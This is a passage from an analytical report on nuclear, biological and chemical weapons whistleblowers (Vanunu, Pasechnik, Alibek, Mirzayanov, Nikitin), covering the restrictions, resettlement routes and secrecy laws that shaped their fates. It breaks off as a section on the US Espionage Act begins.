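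The government was protecting both a secret and its policy of "nuclear ambiguity", under which Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004) explains that Vanunu's disclosures undermined this policy. Public suspicion alone had not done so, but a named witness with photographs was much harder to ignore. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll from ten years earlier in which 62 percent of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb. Critics of the government suspect that it also had a financial motive for this policy, because American law restricts aid to countries that spread nuclear weapons, and an open admission could have put billions of dollars at risk.

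The case against Vanunu is stronger than his supporters usually admit. He broke a promise he had made freely, searched departments where he did not work, and disclosed production methods as well as the existence of the weapons. Much of what he gave the newspaper was production detail that a state could keep secret even under the Tshwane Principles. Yet Barnaby relied on the exact flow rates to verify the quantities of plutonium. The *Sunday Times* could have used the technical detail to check the story and printed much less of that detail, but Vanunu would still have broken Israeli law by handing it over.

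If Israel had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its nuclear weapons would have violated the treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects members' nuclear sites, could have pursued the violation. In a letter from prison in 2000, Vanunu wrote that he hoped to travel to the agency in Vienna and testify. But Israel had not put Dimona under the agency's safeguards, so his evidence would have given inspectors no right to enter the plant. He could appeal only to public opinion, and Israel kept the reactor running.

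Vanunu spent more than 11 years of his sentence in solitary confinement, until March 1998. Hall reports that an Israeli member of parliament said the security services, not a court, had ordered the isolation. The authorities also refused him parole because he would not promise to stay silent about Dimona and his kidnapping.

### Restrictions that the government renews every year

Two days before Vanunu left prison on 21 April 2004, officials signed orders to keep him in the country and away from foreigners. The interior minister used emergency regulations from 1948 to impose a twelve-month ban on his leaving Israel. A military commander, relying on regulations the British issued in 1945, forbade him to have any contact with foreigners, use internet chatrooms, enter an embassy, or go within 500 metres of a border crossing or airport. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (2004) lists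 further conditions, such as giving 24 hours' notice before leaving his city and saying exactly where he would go.

The association and Vanunu challenged both orders, and the Supreme Court rejected the challenge in July 2004. The judges accepted that every person has a right to leave Israel, but held that the minister could restrict that right if the risk to security was substantial and the restriction was proportionate. They relied mainly on what Vanunu had written in prison. In a letter of November 1998, he wrote that once free he would publish all the secrets he had. In another, he offered to work for foreign intelligence services. Guards had also found notebooks in his cell with detailed diagrams of the Dimona plant, which he had drawn from memory and labelled in Hebrew and then English. His lawyers said he had drawn them to exercise his mind in isolation, but the judges did not believe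 this explanation.

The letters are good evidence of what Vanunu intended, and a court could hardly ignore them. It is harder to judge whether he still knew anything harmful. Barnaby gave a written opinion that the 1986 interviews had drawn out everything Vanunu knew, and Ray Kidder, an American nuclear weapons scientist, said he was ready to challenge any official claim that Vanunu had technical information not already public. The government's experts told the judges that the notebooks contained unpublished secrets. Vanunu's lawyers agreed to let the experts testify in a closed session without him or the lawyers present, and the lawyers saw only the unclassified parts of the written opinions, so nobody on his side could test the finding that decided the case.

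Unlike a prison sentence, restrictions based on this reasoning can also continue indefinitely, because a government can always claim that a person still remembers something. The court pointed out in 2004 that the exit ban lasted only a year and that the minister would have to reconsider it, but he and his successors have renewed it every time. The Supreme Court rejected further challenges in 2010, in 2017 and on 3 December 2019. By the last ruling, Vanunu's information was more than 30 years old, but the judges still thought it nearly certain that he would publish what he knew if they lifted the restrictions.

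Vanunu went back to prison once. In 2007 a court convicted him of breaking the restrictions, mainly by talking to foreign journalists, and sentenced him to six months, which a higher court cut to three. According to Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010), he refused to do community service in West Jerusalem instead because he feared that members of the public would attack him, and he began the three months on 23 May 2010. In 2017 a Jerusalem court gave him a two-month suspended sentence for another violation.

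The ban on contact with foreigners allowed some exceptions. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court* reported that the state had given Vanunu permission both times he had asked to speak to foreigners. But +972 Magazine's *Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu* reports that he was later refused permission to address the British Parliament, although 54 of its members had invited him.

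### Asking for asylum from inside Israel

The day after his release, Vanunu asked Norway for asylum and a passport. Norway's immigration directorate was prepared to grant asylum, but the government decided that it could not accept an application from someone outside Norway. Documents that became public in 2008 showed that there was another reason. Erna Solberg, a member of the government who later became prime minister, had considered that getting him out might look like an action against Israel and harm Norway's role in the Middle East. She defended the decision when the documents came out.

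Sweden turned Vanunu down because it did not accept asylum applications from abroad, and Ireland would have required him to leave Israel first. Canada and Denmark also refused him. Asylum seekers must normally leave their own country before applying, which Vanunu could not do because of the exit ban. In 1986 he had spent months in Australia and weeks in Britain, where he could have applied in person.

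Vanunu tried repeatedly to change his citizenship. In 1998 he asked Israel to revoke it, but the interior minister refused because he had no other citizenship. After his release he asked Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian president, for Palestinian citizenship. A new law later allowed Israel to revoke some convicts' citizenship even if this left them stateless, so he applied again, hoping Israel would then expel him. The Supreme Court rejected that petition in 2012.

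In May 2015 Vanunu married Kristin Joachimsen, a Norwegian professor of theology, in Jerusalem. The next month a Norwegian minister said his government had asked Israel to let Vanunu leave on humanitarian grounds, and in August the couple applied for family reunification. Norway eventually agreed to let him join his wife there, according to Jewish News' *Nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu invited to immigrate to Norway*. She had a job and a home in Oslo, but he still could not go because Israel kept the exit ban in force.

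Vanunu, aged 73, was still in Israel under these restrictions at the end of September 2026. For years he had posted on Twitter on the first of every month that he was waiting for his freedom. In July 2024 he wrote on the account, which no longer exists, that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions for another year and that his next post would come when he was free.

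## Vladimir Pasechnik, Ken Alibek and the resettlement of Soviet weapons scientists

In 1986 Britain left Mordechai Vanunu's safety to the journalists who were checking his story. Three years later it did far more for Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad that secretly worked on biological weapons. While visiting France in October 1989, Pasechnik asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. Officials flew him to England and questioned him in a safe house. Ken Alibek, a more senior official in the same program, fled to the United States in 1992.

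Pasechnik and Alibek revealed that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike Vanunu, they exposed a treaty violation by a rival of the West, and Western governments were eager to hear about it.

### What Pasechnik disclosed

Western governments had suspected a Soviet program since 1979, when anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. British and American intelligence services collected much more evidence in the 1980s. But David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who later inspected the Soviet sites, wrote in the *Verification Yearbook 2002* that it took Pasechnik's account to get the attention of senior policy makers (Kelly, 2002).

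Pasechnik described Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology business. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* lists anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus among the diseases the laboratories worked on. The program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Christopher Davis, who had worked in British intelligence, counted 52 sites in *Nuclear blindness* (1999) and wrote that genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of them.

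An informant is especially useful against a biological weapons program because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Satellite photographs of a building don't show what is growing in the tanks inside. Pasechnik knew what was in them because he had run one of the institutes.

### How Moscow responded

Pasechnik could have achieved little by complaining through an official channel. Internal Soviet documents, which Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that the people at the top of any such channel were hiding the violation. In January 1990 the foreign ministry cautiously proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange of information would contradict every Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed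 down the next day. Two Communist Party staff members then complained that the deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" information on the subject, although his draft had gone to only 15 people.

The British and American governments also moved quietly. President George Bush did not raise the matter when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta that December, about five weeks after Pasechnik's defection. On 14 May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party leadership, sent Gorbachev a history of the program that Hoffman calls very selective. Soviet officials were lying to Gorbachev as well as to foreigners. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

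This quiet approach did not stop the Soviet generals from denying everything, and it spared them public pressure. The argument for it is that Gorbachev was losing power at home while the two sides negotiated over the future of Germany, and a public accusation might have helped the generals who wanted to deny everything.

### How inspectors checked the story

Gorbachev eventually invited British and American experts to visit. Diplomats spent months negotiating which sites the experts could see and for how long, which gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, all of which Pasechnik had known well.

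Kelly describes a series of evasions. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. The team found no single piece of conclusive proof, but what it saw matched Pasechnik's account of the sites.

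Kelly was judging an inspection he had taken part in, and the teams' reports were still classified when he wrote. The Soviet documents are better evidence that Pasechnik told the truth, because the officials who wrote them did not want to confirm his story.

Alibek provided another check. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988 and, as he recounts in his memoir *Biohazard*, resigned and escaped with his family in 1992. He knew more than Pasechnik about the organization as a whole. He had also taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, so he could tell the Americans how his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

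Alibek's figures, like Vanunu's, should be treated with some care. Alibek (1999) told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat had over half of the program's staff, which implies a total of fewer than 64,000. Davis gives at least 50,000 for Biopreparat and another 15,000 for the defence ministry's own laboratories, so they roughly agree on the total but not on how it was divided. Other accounts describe the employees as scientists. The Independent quotes an American expert's figure of perhaps 60,000 scientists, which almost certainly includes technicians, guards and drivers.

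Alibek's claims about things outside his job had weaker support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007), he told American agencies that several Soviet specialists had gone to Iraq and North Korea, and that both countries might have obtained smallpox. Inspectors could test what he said about buildings he had managed, but they had no comparable way to test a report about where former colleagues had gone. A defector whose standing depends on his information also has some reason to keep producing it.

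### The Russian admission and what followed

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in violation of the treaty. Kelly thinks the inspections encouraged him to do so. Yeltsin also had a political reason to be frank, since he was describing the misconduct of a state that no longer existed. He made the admission before Alibek reached the United States, so the credit belongs mainly to Pasechnik. Alibek's information mattered more in judging whether the work had stopped. Davis writes that after Alibek's defection, the two governments were certain enough the work was continuing that they openly challenged Russia as late as 1993.

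By then the three countries had signed the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992, under which Russia would accept visits to any non-military biological site. Teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them, they found signs of illegal work after 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. Russia never let them into the military laboratories. The process ended in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state and got no answer.

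Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some equipment, and other sites changed to civilian uses, though Kelly could not tell how much of this was due to the inspections and how much to Russia's economic collapse. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Vladimir Putin reversed the admission after he came to power in 1999, and that Russia has since claimed the program was purely defensive. The two defectors could not have filled the remaining gap in knowledge because, as Zilinskas points out, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the highest level.

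Russia demanded visits in return for the inspections, and its inspectors went to two American sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft agreement on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. That decision left the convention without an inspectorate to which a later scientist in Pasechnik's position could report.

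### How resettlement works

A government usually resettles an informant because one of its intelligence services has judged what the person knows, confirmed their identity and recommended admission. The service may also arrange travel, housing and money. The Spectator (1993) claimed to be the first British publication to print Pasechnik's name, more than three years after he arrived. Alibek spent about a year answering the CIA's questions, according to The Independent, and shortened his name from Kanatjan Alibekov.

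Section 7 of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, now section 3508 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, gives the CIA an unusual power to bring such people into the United States. If the director of the agency, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service agree that a foreigner's admission is in the interest of national security or essential to the intelligence mission, the government must admit the person and their immediate family as permanent residents, even if immigration law would normally exclude them. This waiver matters for someone like Alibek, who had spent his career making illegal weapons.

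The limit is 100 people a year, and family members count towards it, so a weapons scientist who brings a spouse and three children uses five places. When Congress was considering the bill, the CIA argued that it had a highly specialized interest in admitting a very limited number of people. The law gives informants no way to apply or to appeal a refusal, and it does not require the agency to publish how many people it admits. It also makes no provision for income, housing or a new identity, which leaves these to the agency's discretion.

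An informant may therefore have no remedy if the agency stops paying. A former diplomat from a Soviet-bloc country and his wife claimed that the CIA had promised to support them for life in return for spying. They said the agency resettled them and paid them a stipend, stopped paying once the husband earned enough, and refused to start again after he lost his job in 1997. In Tenet v. Doe (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the courts could not hear the claim because it depended on proving a secret espionage agreement. An informant who had agreed to collect evidence for the CIA before leaving home would probably meet the same obstacle.

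### Visas for scientists and for people who inform on crime

Congress created a more open route after the Soviet Union collapsed. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* offered up to 750 visas to scientists and engineers from the former Soviet republics with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. Spouses and children did not count towards the limit. The scientists could apply for themselves, without a job offer.

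To be eligible, the scientists also did not need to reveal anything or to have questioned their work. The purpose of resettlement was to stop them from selling their skills to hostile governments.

About 300 of the 750 visas were still unused when the program expired in October 1996, according to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005). One difficulty was that applicants had to document their expertise and previous work, and they could not easily get references from secret weapons institutes. Congress reopened the program in September 2002 for four years and raised the limit to 950. New rules replaced the old paperwork with a letter from the State Department, which had been in contact with many of the scientists. The rules took effect only in May 2005, 16 months before the program ended in September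 2006. Congress has not amended the Act to extend it again.

A third route, the S visa, has been available since 1994 to people who inform on crime or terrorism. A law enforcement agency must request it for the informant. The visa lasts up to three years, during which the holder must report regularly to the attorney general and give up most rights to contest deportation. An informant who has helped as promised may then receive permanent residence.

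| Route into the United States | Who decides | Limit | In force in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7 of the CIA Act | CIA director, attorney general and head of immigration | 100 people a year, including family | Yes |
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act | Immigration service, later with a State Department letter | 750 scientists in total, later 950, plus family | No |
| S visa for informants on crime | Attorney general | 200 informants a year, plus family | Yes |
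| S visa for informants on terrorism | Attorney general and secretary of state | 50 informants a year, plus family | Yes |

The S visa would rarely suit someone reporting a treaty violation, because the informant must know about a criminal or terrorist organization, and a foreign government's weapons ministry is normally neither. Section 7 is therefore the main American tool designed for a person like Alibek, and it is available only if the CIA wants him.

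### What the host government wants

Pasechnik and Alibek were senior officials who could offer their host countries years of secrets about a rival's weapons. A technician with one photograph of an illegal laboratory might be just as honest and give inspectors the lead they need, but would be much less useful to an intelligence service. An informant against one of the host's allies might even be a liability, as Vanunu's experience with Norway suggests. Choosing whom to resettle by their intelligence value makes sense for an intelligence service, but it is a poor way to enforce a treaty that is supposed to bind allies and rivals equally.

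The host also decides who else learns about the violation. Britain shared Pasechnik's information with the United States, but the convention had many other members that had given up biological weapons on the understanding that the Soviet Union had done so too. The inspection teams sent their reports only to London and Washington. The convention allows a member to complain to the United Nations Security Council, but Kelly expected Russia to veto any inquiry there. Even so, the other members would have learned from a formal complaint that something was wrong.

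An informant who accepts help from an intelligence service also makes the treason charge easier to prove. Whatever his motives, Pasechnik did much the same as a defecting spy when he left his country without permission and described its most secret weapons to British officials in a safe house. Even the German exception for illegal secrets offers little protection to a scientist who goes to a foreign government. Once it is known that a foreign intelligence service is housing and paying the informant, the accused government can tell its own public that the story is enemy propaganda.

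### Whether resettled people are safe

There is no public record of a Russian attack on Pasechnik or Alibek. Pasechnik died of a stroke in Wiltshire in November 2001, aged 64 (Saxon, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*). Alibek lived openly enough to testify before Congress and publish a memoir. Timing may have helped keep them safe, since the Soviet Union collapsed soon after Pasechnik left and the new Russian government at first admitted that the program had existed.

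Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer, was less fortunate. He had spied for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, so he was an agent rather than an informant in this sense. Russia caught him, pardoned him and sent him to Britain in a 2010 spy exchange. In March 2018 Russian operatives poisoned him and his daughter, who was visiting from Russia, with a nerve agent at his home in Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself with nerve agent from a discarded perfume bottle.

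British officials had considered the risk to Skripal fairly low because of the pardon. The BBC's *The Skripal poisonings* reports that senior intelligence officials later admitted this was a mistake. In December 2025, a public inquiry found failings in how officials had managed Skripal, but concluded that they had assessed the risk reasonably and that, on that assessment, he did not need a new identity, according to a minister's summary in Westminster Brief's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry*. Yet the inquiry also found that only hiding him completely under a new identity could have prevented the attack, as an MP quoted in Hansard's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry Debate* (2025).

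Skripal had a say in his own security, and he did not want a new identity. A scientist might refuse one because their degrees and publications are in the old name, so changing it can end their career. A new identity can also mean cutting off friends and relatives. It makes public testimony about a violation less effective too, because a witness who has vanished is much less persuasive than one who can answer questions.

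A new identity also does not protect relatives who stay behind. Section 7 covers only immediate family, so parents, brothers and sisters may remain within reach of the government the informant has exposed, as Vanunu's brother did. An intelligence service can sometimes delay an escape until a spouse and children are ready to leave, but each extra person who knows about the plan makes the authorities more likely to find out.

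## Vil Mirzayanov, Alexander Nikitin and Russian secrecy law

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a secret institute in Moscow, stayed in the country and went to newspapers, whereas Pasechnik and Alibek left and told foreign governments about Soviet weapons. Mirzayanov revealed that his colleagues had developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, while diplomats were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Prosecutors charged him under a secrecy rule that the government wrote after his arrest, then dropped the case in 1994. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer accused of treason for his part in a report on radioactive pollution from submarines, though the same charges would probably succeed today.

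### What Mirzayanov published

Mirzayanov had worked on chemical weapons for more than 25 years when he first spoke out in October 1991. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons*, he alleged that Moscow had developed extremely lethal nerve agents in a secret program called Foliant. He lost his job the following February. In September 1992 he and Lev Fedorov, a chemist and environmental activist, published a second article in the weekly *Moscow News*. Less than two weeks earlier, negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* by the American senator Moynihan (1994).

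The two chemists also visited Will Englund, the *Baltimore Sun*'s Moscow correspondent, the day before the article appeared. Englund recalled in the NZ Herald that they hoped a story in the West would give them some security, because Russia depended on American aid. Vanunu had no comparable source of pressure on Israel.

Mirzayanov also disclosed much less than Vanunu. He revealed that the weapon existed and how strong it was, but he published no formulas and argued that he had never had access to technical information about making it. He had once run the institute's counterintelligence department, according to The Moscow Times, so he must have had a good idea of what to leave out.

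Waller (2016), writing in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* while the case was still open, reports that the chemists had complained inside the system without success. When a leak poisoned Andrei Zheleznyakov during a test in 1987, the KGB told his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage, and he received a disability pension on condition that he kept quiet. Anatoly Kuntsevich, the general who later ran Russia's chemical disarmament, had shared a Lenin Prize for the Novichok work, so a complaint to the disarmament office would have gone to one of the people responsible for the weapon.

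It is less clear that Russia was breaking a treaty. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after Mirzayanov's arrest, and the convention took effect only in 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'* (1994) noted that Russia had promised to end large-scale production of chemical weapons but not specifically to stop developing them. Waller describes a 1989 agreement with Washington that required each side to list the compounds it was developing, and Russia had supplied no list by December 1993. Mirzayanov had therefore exposed a probable breach of Russia's duty to inform the United States, and a weapon that the convention would make illegal.

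### A secret rule written after the arrest

The security ministry arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992 and released him from Lefortovo prison after 11 days. But the list of state secrets did not mention chemical weapons. The journalist David Wise, in an article that Moynihan put on the Senate record, guessed that officials had left them off to avoid admitting that Russia possessed any. On 30 March 1993 the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed an order marked "Top Secret" that added chemical weapons to the list. Mirzayanov, who faced up to eight years in prison, found the order while preparing his defence.

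Investigators also pursued people who repeated the story. They questioned Englund for three hours and demanded notes and documents from two Russian publications. Vladimir Uglev, a chemist who had helped design the agents, confirmed the program in early 1993 and lost his job. He hoped that his immunity as a local councillor would protect him from prosecution. The charges also undermined the government's position, because officials could not easily deny that the program existed while prosecuting people for revealing it.

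The trial opened behind closed doors on 24 January 1994. Russia's six-week-old constitution barred courts from applying unpublished laws that affect people's rights. Mirzayanov's lawyer relied on this rule, but the three judges rejected every motion. When Mirzayanov refused to take part, they sent him to another Moscow jail, Sailor's Silence. According to The Independent, the case then went back to the prosecutor for further investigation, and on 11 March the prosecutor's office announced that it had dropped all charges.

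No judge had ruled the secret order invalid, so Mirzayanov was released more for political reasons than legal ones. The United States had protested repeatedly, including just before President Clinton visited Moscow that January. The foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, said that President Yeltsin was eager to see the case end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994). Foreign scientists had helped keep the case in the news. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, argued that if Russia continued the prosecution, the world would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth. The weak legal basis probably mattered too, because it gave the prosecutor a respectable reason to drop the case.

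Mirzayanov then sued, and a district court ordered the prosecutor's office and his former institute to pay him 30 million rubles, about $15,500, according to The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*. The newspaper later reported that a higher court had overturned the award. Mirzayanov moved to the United States in the mid-1990s.

### How long the agents stayed off the treaty's lists

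The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. The lists determine which chemicals members must routinely declare and open to inspection. In 1994 a Russian newspaper argued that Russia could legally keep its new weapon because the agent and its components were not listed. The newspaper was wrong about the ban, but right that leaving them off the lists would make the weapon easier to hide.

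Uglev wanted Russia to put the agents under international control and disclose their formulas before somebody leaked them. He worried that anyone who knew the method could make the agents from commercially available chemicals. Publishing a formula would help inspectors recognize an agent, but it could also help a poisoner make one. Mirzayanov published chemical structures in a 2008 memoir. Five years later, the scientific advisers to the convention's inspectorate still said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

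Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent on Sergei Skripal in 2018. The convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the list, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than 27 years after the *Moscow News* article. Mirzayanov's warning was accurate, but he had no official body to report to because the inspectorate did not exist in 1992. The treaty that later created it does not protect informants.

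### Nikitin's report on the Northern Fleet

Nikitin had been a senior inspector of nuclear safety at the defence ministry. He retired in November 1992 and signed a promise not to disclose secrets. In 1995 he agreed, for a fee of $1,200, to help Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, with a report on radioactive contamination from Russia's Northern Fleet.

The indictment described conduct by Nikitin that closely resembled spying. In August 1995 he used an officer's pass he had not returned to enter the naval academy in St Petersburg, where an acquaintance lent him secret and top secret books about submarine accidents. He copied details into a notebook and used them in a chapter for Bellona. The prosecution also objected to a passage he had written about the cooling of newer submarine reactors.

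The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, raided Bellona's Murmansk office in October 1995. It arrested Nikitin on 6 February 1996 and charged him with treason in the form of espionage, according to a chronology by Human Rights Watch (1998). He spent ten months in custody. According to Amnesty International's *Russian Federation* (2000), the charges carried up to 20 years.

When the case first came to trial in October 1998, the judges found the indictment too vague and told investigators to check whether Nikitin could have got the material from public sources. The court acquitted him on 29 December 1999, after a second trial. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 17 April 2000, and its presidium rejected a final challenge that September.

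### Why the courts acquitted him

The St Petersburg judges, whose reasoning Bellona translated in *Nikitin case* (2000), began with Article 29 of the constitution, which requires a federal law to determine the list of state secrets. The secrecy law of 1993 named only subjects that officials *could* make secret, and left the list to a decree that the president had to publish. Yeltsin did not issue this decree until 30 November 1995, two months after Nikitin had finished his work. The judges concluded that Russian law contained no valid definition of a state secret from 12 December 1993, when the constitution took effect, until the decree appeared.

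Prosecutors had tried to fill the gap with two secret orders from the defence minister. A military expert told the court that his commission had relied on these orders alone to decide that the material was secret. But Article 15 of the constitution bars courts from applying unpublished rules that affect people's rights and duties. Nikitin had left the navy before the minister signed either order. One dated from August 1996, almost a year after the alleged crime, so using it against him also broke the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment.

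Mirzayanov's lawyer had made much the same argument in 1994 and lost. But in December 1995 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state could punish people for passing on secrets only if a published federal law contained the list, and the St Petersburg judges quoted that ruling.

The judges' other main argument concerned the content of the report. Article 7 of the secrecy law forbids officials to classify certain facts, including the state of the environment and accidents that endanger people's health, and the judges held that a citizen could properly regard such information as open. They also found that much of the disputed material had already appeared in a naval magazine, books and the reference work *Jane's Fighting Ships*.

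The Supreme Court added that the treason article in force in 1995 covered giving secrets to a foreign state, and Bellona was only a foreign organization. This helped Nikitin but would not help an informant now. Bellona's *Supreme Court verdict* (2000) shows that the justices relied on this point and on the missing list of secrets. They left the lower court's verdict unchanged but did not discuss Article 7 themselves. Gauslaa (2000), who followed the case for Bellona, overstated the ruling when he claimed that the justices had fully adopted the environmental argument.

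According to Bellona's *Appeal to the Supreme Court lodged by prosecutor* (2000), the prosecutors replied that only people who handle secrets need to know the rules about them. This was reasonable, because Nikitin had held a high clearance and the books he copied were marked top secret, so he almost certainly knew that the navy did not want their contents disclosed. But their argument would let a ministry create crimes in documents that neither the accused nor the public could read.

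### What made the difference

Foreign attention helped both men in different ways. The Russian government wanted American money to destroy its old chemical weapons and dropped the case against Mirzayanov when it became an embarrassment. The FSB resisted foreign calls to end Nikitin's prosecution, and the state kept appealing until September 2000. Publicity and Bellona's support helped him sustain a long defence, but his acquittal depended on judges willing to apply the constitution against the FSB. His lawyer, Yuri Schmidt, said Nikitin was the first person in Russian history to be acquitted of treason, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's nuclear whistleblower lands back in court*.

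The precedent soon weakened. In December 2001 a military court convicted the journalist Grigory Pasko, whose case also involved secret military orders. A jury acquitted the physicist Valentin Danilov of spying for China in 2003, but the Supreme Court ordered another trial, and he was sentenced to 14 years in prison. Parliament removed juries from treason trials at the end of 2008.

### The law in 2026

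Parliament has also closed most of the gaps that Nikitin used. Since 1997 the secrecy law has contained its own list of secrets, which includes the content and results of weapons research. The criminal code that took effect the same year extended treason to foreign organizations. A 2012 amendment added international organizations. It also made it treason to give a foreign state or organization financial, technical, advisory or "other" help in acting against Russia's security, even if the help involves no secret. In 2024 a court sentenced Ksenia Karelina, a Russian-American, to 12 years for donating about $50 to a charity that supported Ukraine.

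In July 2022 parliament created the offence of confidential cooperation. A Russian citizen commits it by establishing a confidential relationship with a foreign state or a foreign or international organization in order to help it act against Russia's security. Prosecutors can charge someone with it before that person has handed anything over. The next year parliament raised the maximum penalty for treason from 20 years to life.

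| Offence | What it covers | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Treason (article 275) | Espionage, passing on state secrets, joining an enemy, or helping a foreign or international body act against Russia's security | 12 to 20 years, or life |
| Confidential cooperation (article 275.1) | A confidential relationship with such a body, meant to help it act against Russia's security | 3 to 8 years |
| Disclosing a state secret (article 283) | Disclosure, short of treason, by a person entrusted with the secret | Up to 4 years, or 3 to 7 if it has grave consequences |

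Recent cases against scientists suggest that courts apply these laws harshly. Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, specialists in hypersonic flight at an institute in Novosibirsk, were sentenced to 14 and 15 years for treason in 2024. Their colleagues had said in an open letter that the institute's experts checked the men's publications and conference papers and found nothing restricted. In 2023, Valery Golubkin was sentenced to 12 years over reports for a European project on a civilian hypersonic aircraft. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence. None of these men was reporting a violation, but if official approval did not protect scientists who shared research, someone who reported a violation without approval could expect even less leniency.

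### Would either defence work now?

Today Nikitin could not argue that Russia had no valid list of secrets, or that the treason article left out foreign organizations. The constitution still contains the rule against unpublished laws, but prosecutors can cite the published list and use secret orders only to fill in the details. Nikitin could also go to prison just for working with Bellona, because Russia declared the group an "undesirable organization" in 2023.

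His best remaining argument would be Article 7. He could also argue that his material fell outside the published list of secrets. That was Gauslaa's main reason for thinking in 2000 that the courts would have acquitted him under the amended secrecy law too. Either argument might have persuaded judges then, but the closed trials since give little reason to expect that it would now.

Article 7 would in theory help someone in Mirzayanov's position today more than it could have helped him. It also forbids officials to classify violations of the law by state bodies. The Chemical Weapons Convention now binds Russia, and the constitution makes Russia's treaties part of its legal system. A chemist who revealed a Novichok laboratory could therefore argue that its existence could not lawfully be classified. The German rule protects such a person more explicitly because it names violations of arms limits,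 but the Russian wording is broad enough to include them.

The judges would first have to accept that the laboratory was illegal. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons, and Russian authorities insist that Novichok does not exist, according to the investigative news outlet Proekt. The government's own experts could testify in a closed courtroom that the work was defensive. The government could even treat the report as false under a 2022 law that punishes spreading "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison in the gravest cases.

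If the chemist went to the convention's inspectors instead of a newspaper, Article 7 might not help at all. It limits what counts as a secret, but prosecutors could charge the chemist with helping an international organization act against Russia's security, even if no secret was disclosed. The defence could argue that checking compliance with a treaty Russia has joined does not threaten its security. That argument is sound but unlikely to persuade a Russian court today.

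The chemist would also have less help from abroad. Western governments no longer give Russia the aid that Mirzayanov's trial put at risk, and the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints about anything Russia has done since 16 September 2022. Neither man's defence would be likely to succeed now, and an informant with similar evidence would be much safer leaving Russia before disclosing it.

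## The United States Espionage Act and the official channels for complaints

In Russia, the argument that the state had no valid published list of secrets helped acquit Alexander Nikitin. That argument would not help an American informant, because the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917, is public. The Act has no exception for people who reveal a crime. Employees with secret information can lawfully complain to an inspector general and then to Congress, but in 2019 and again in 2025, the office of the country's intelligence chief delayed a complaint on its way to Congress.

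### What prosecutors have to prove

Prosecutors mostly rely on the Espionage Act in leak cases, although other statutes can apply (Mulligan and Elsea, *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, 2023). Sections 793, 794 and 798 matter most to an informant.

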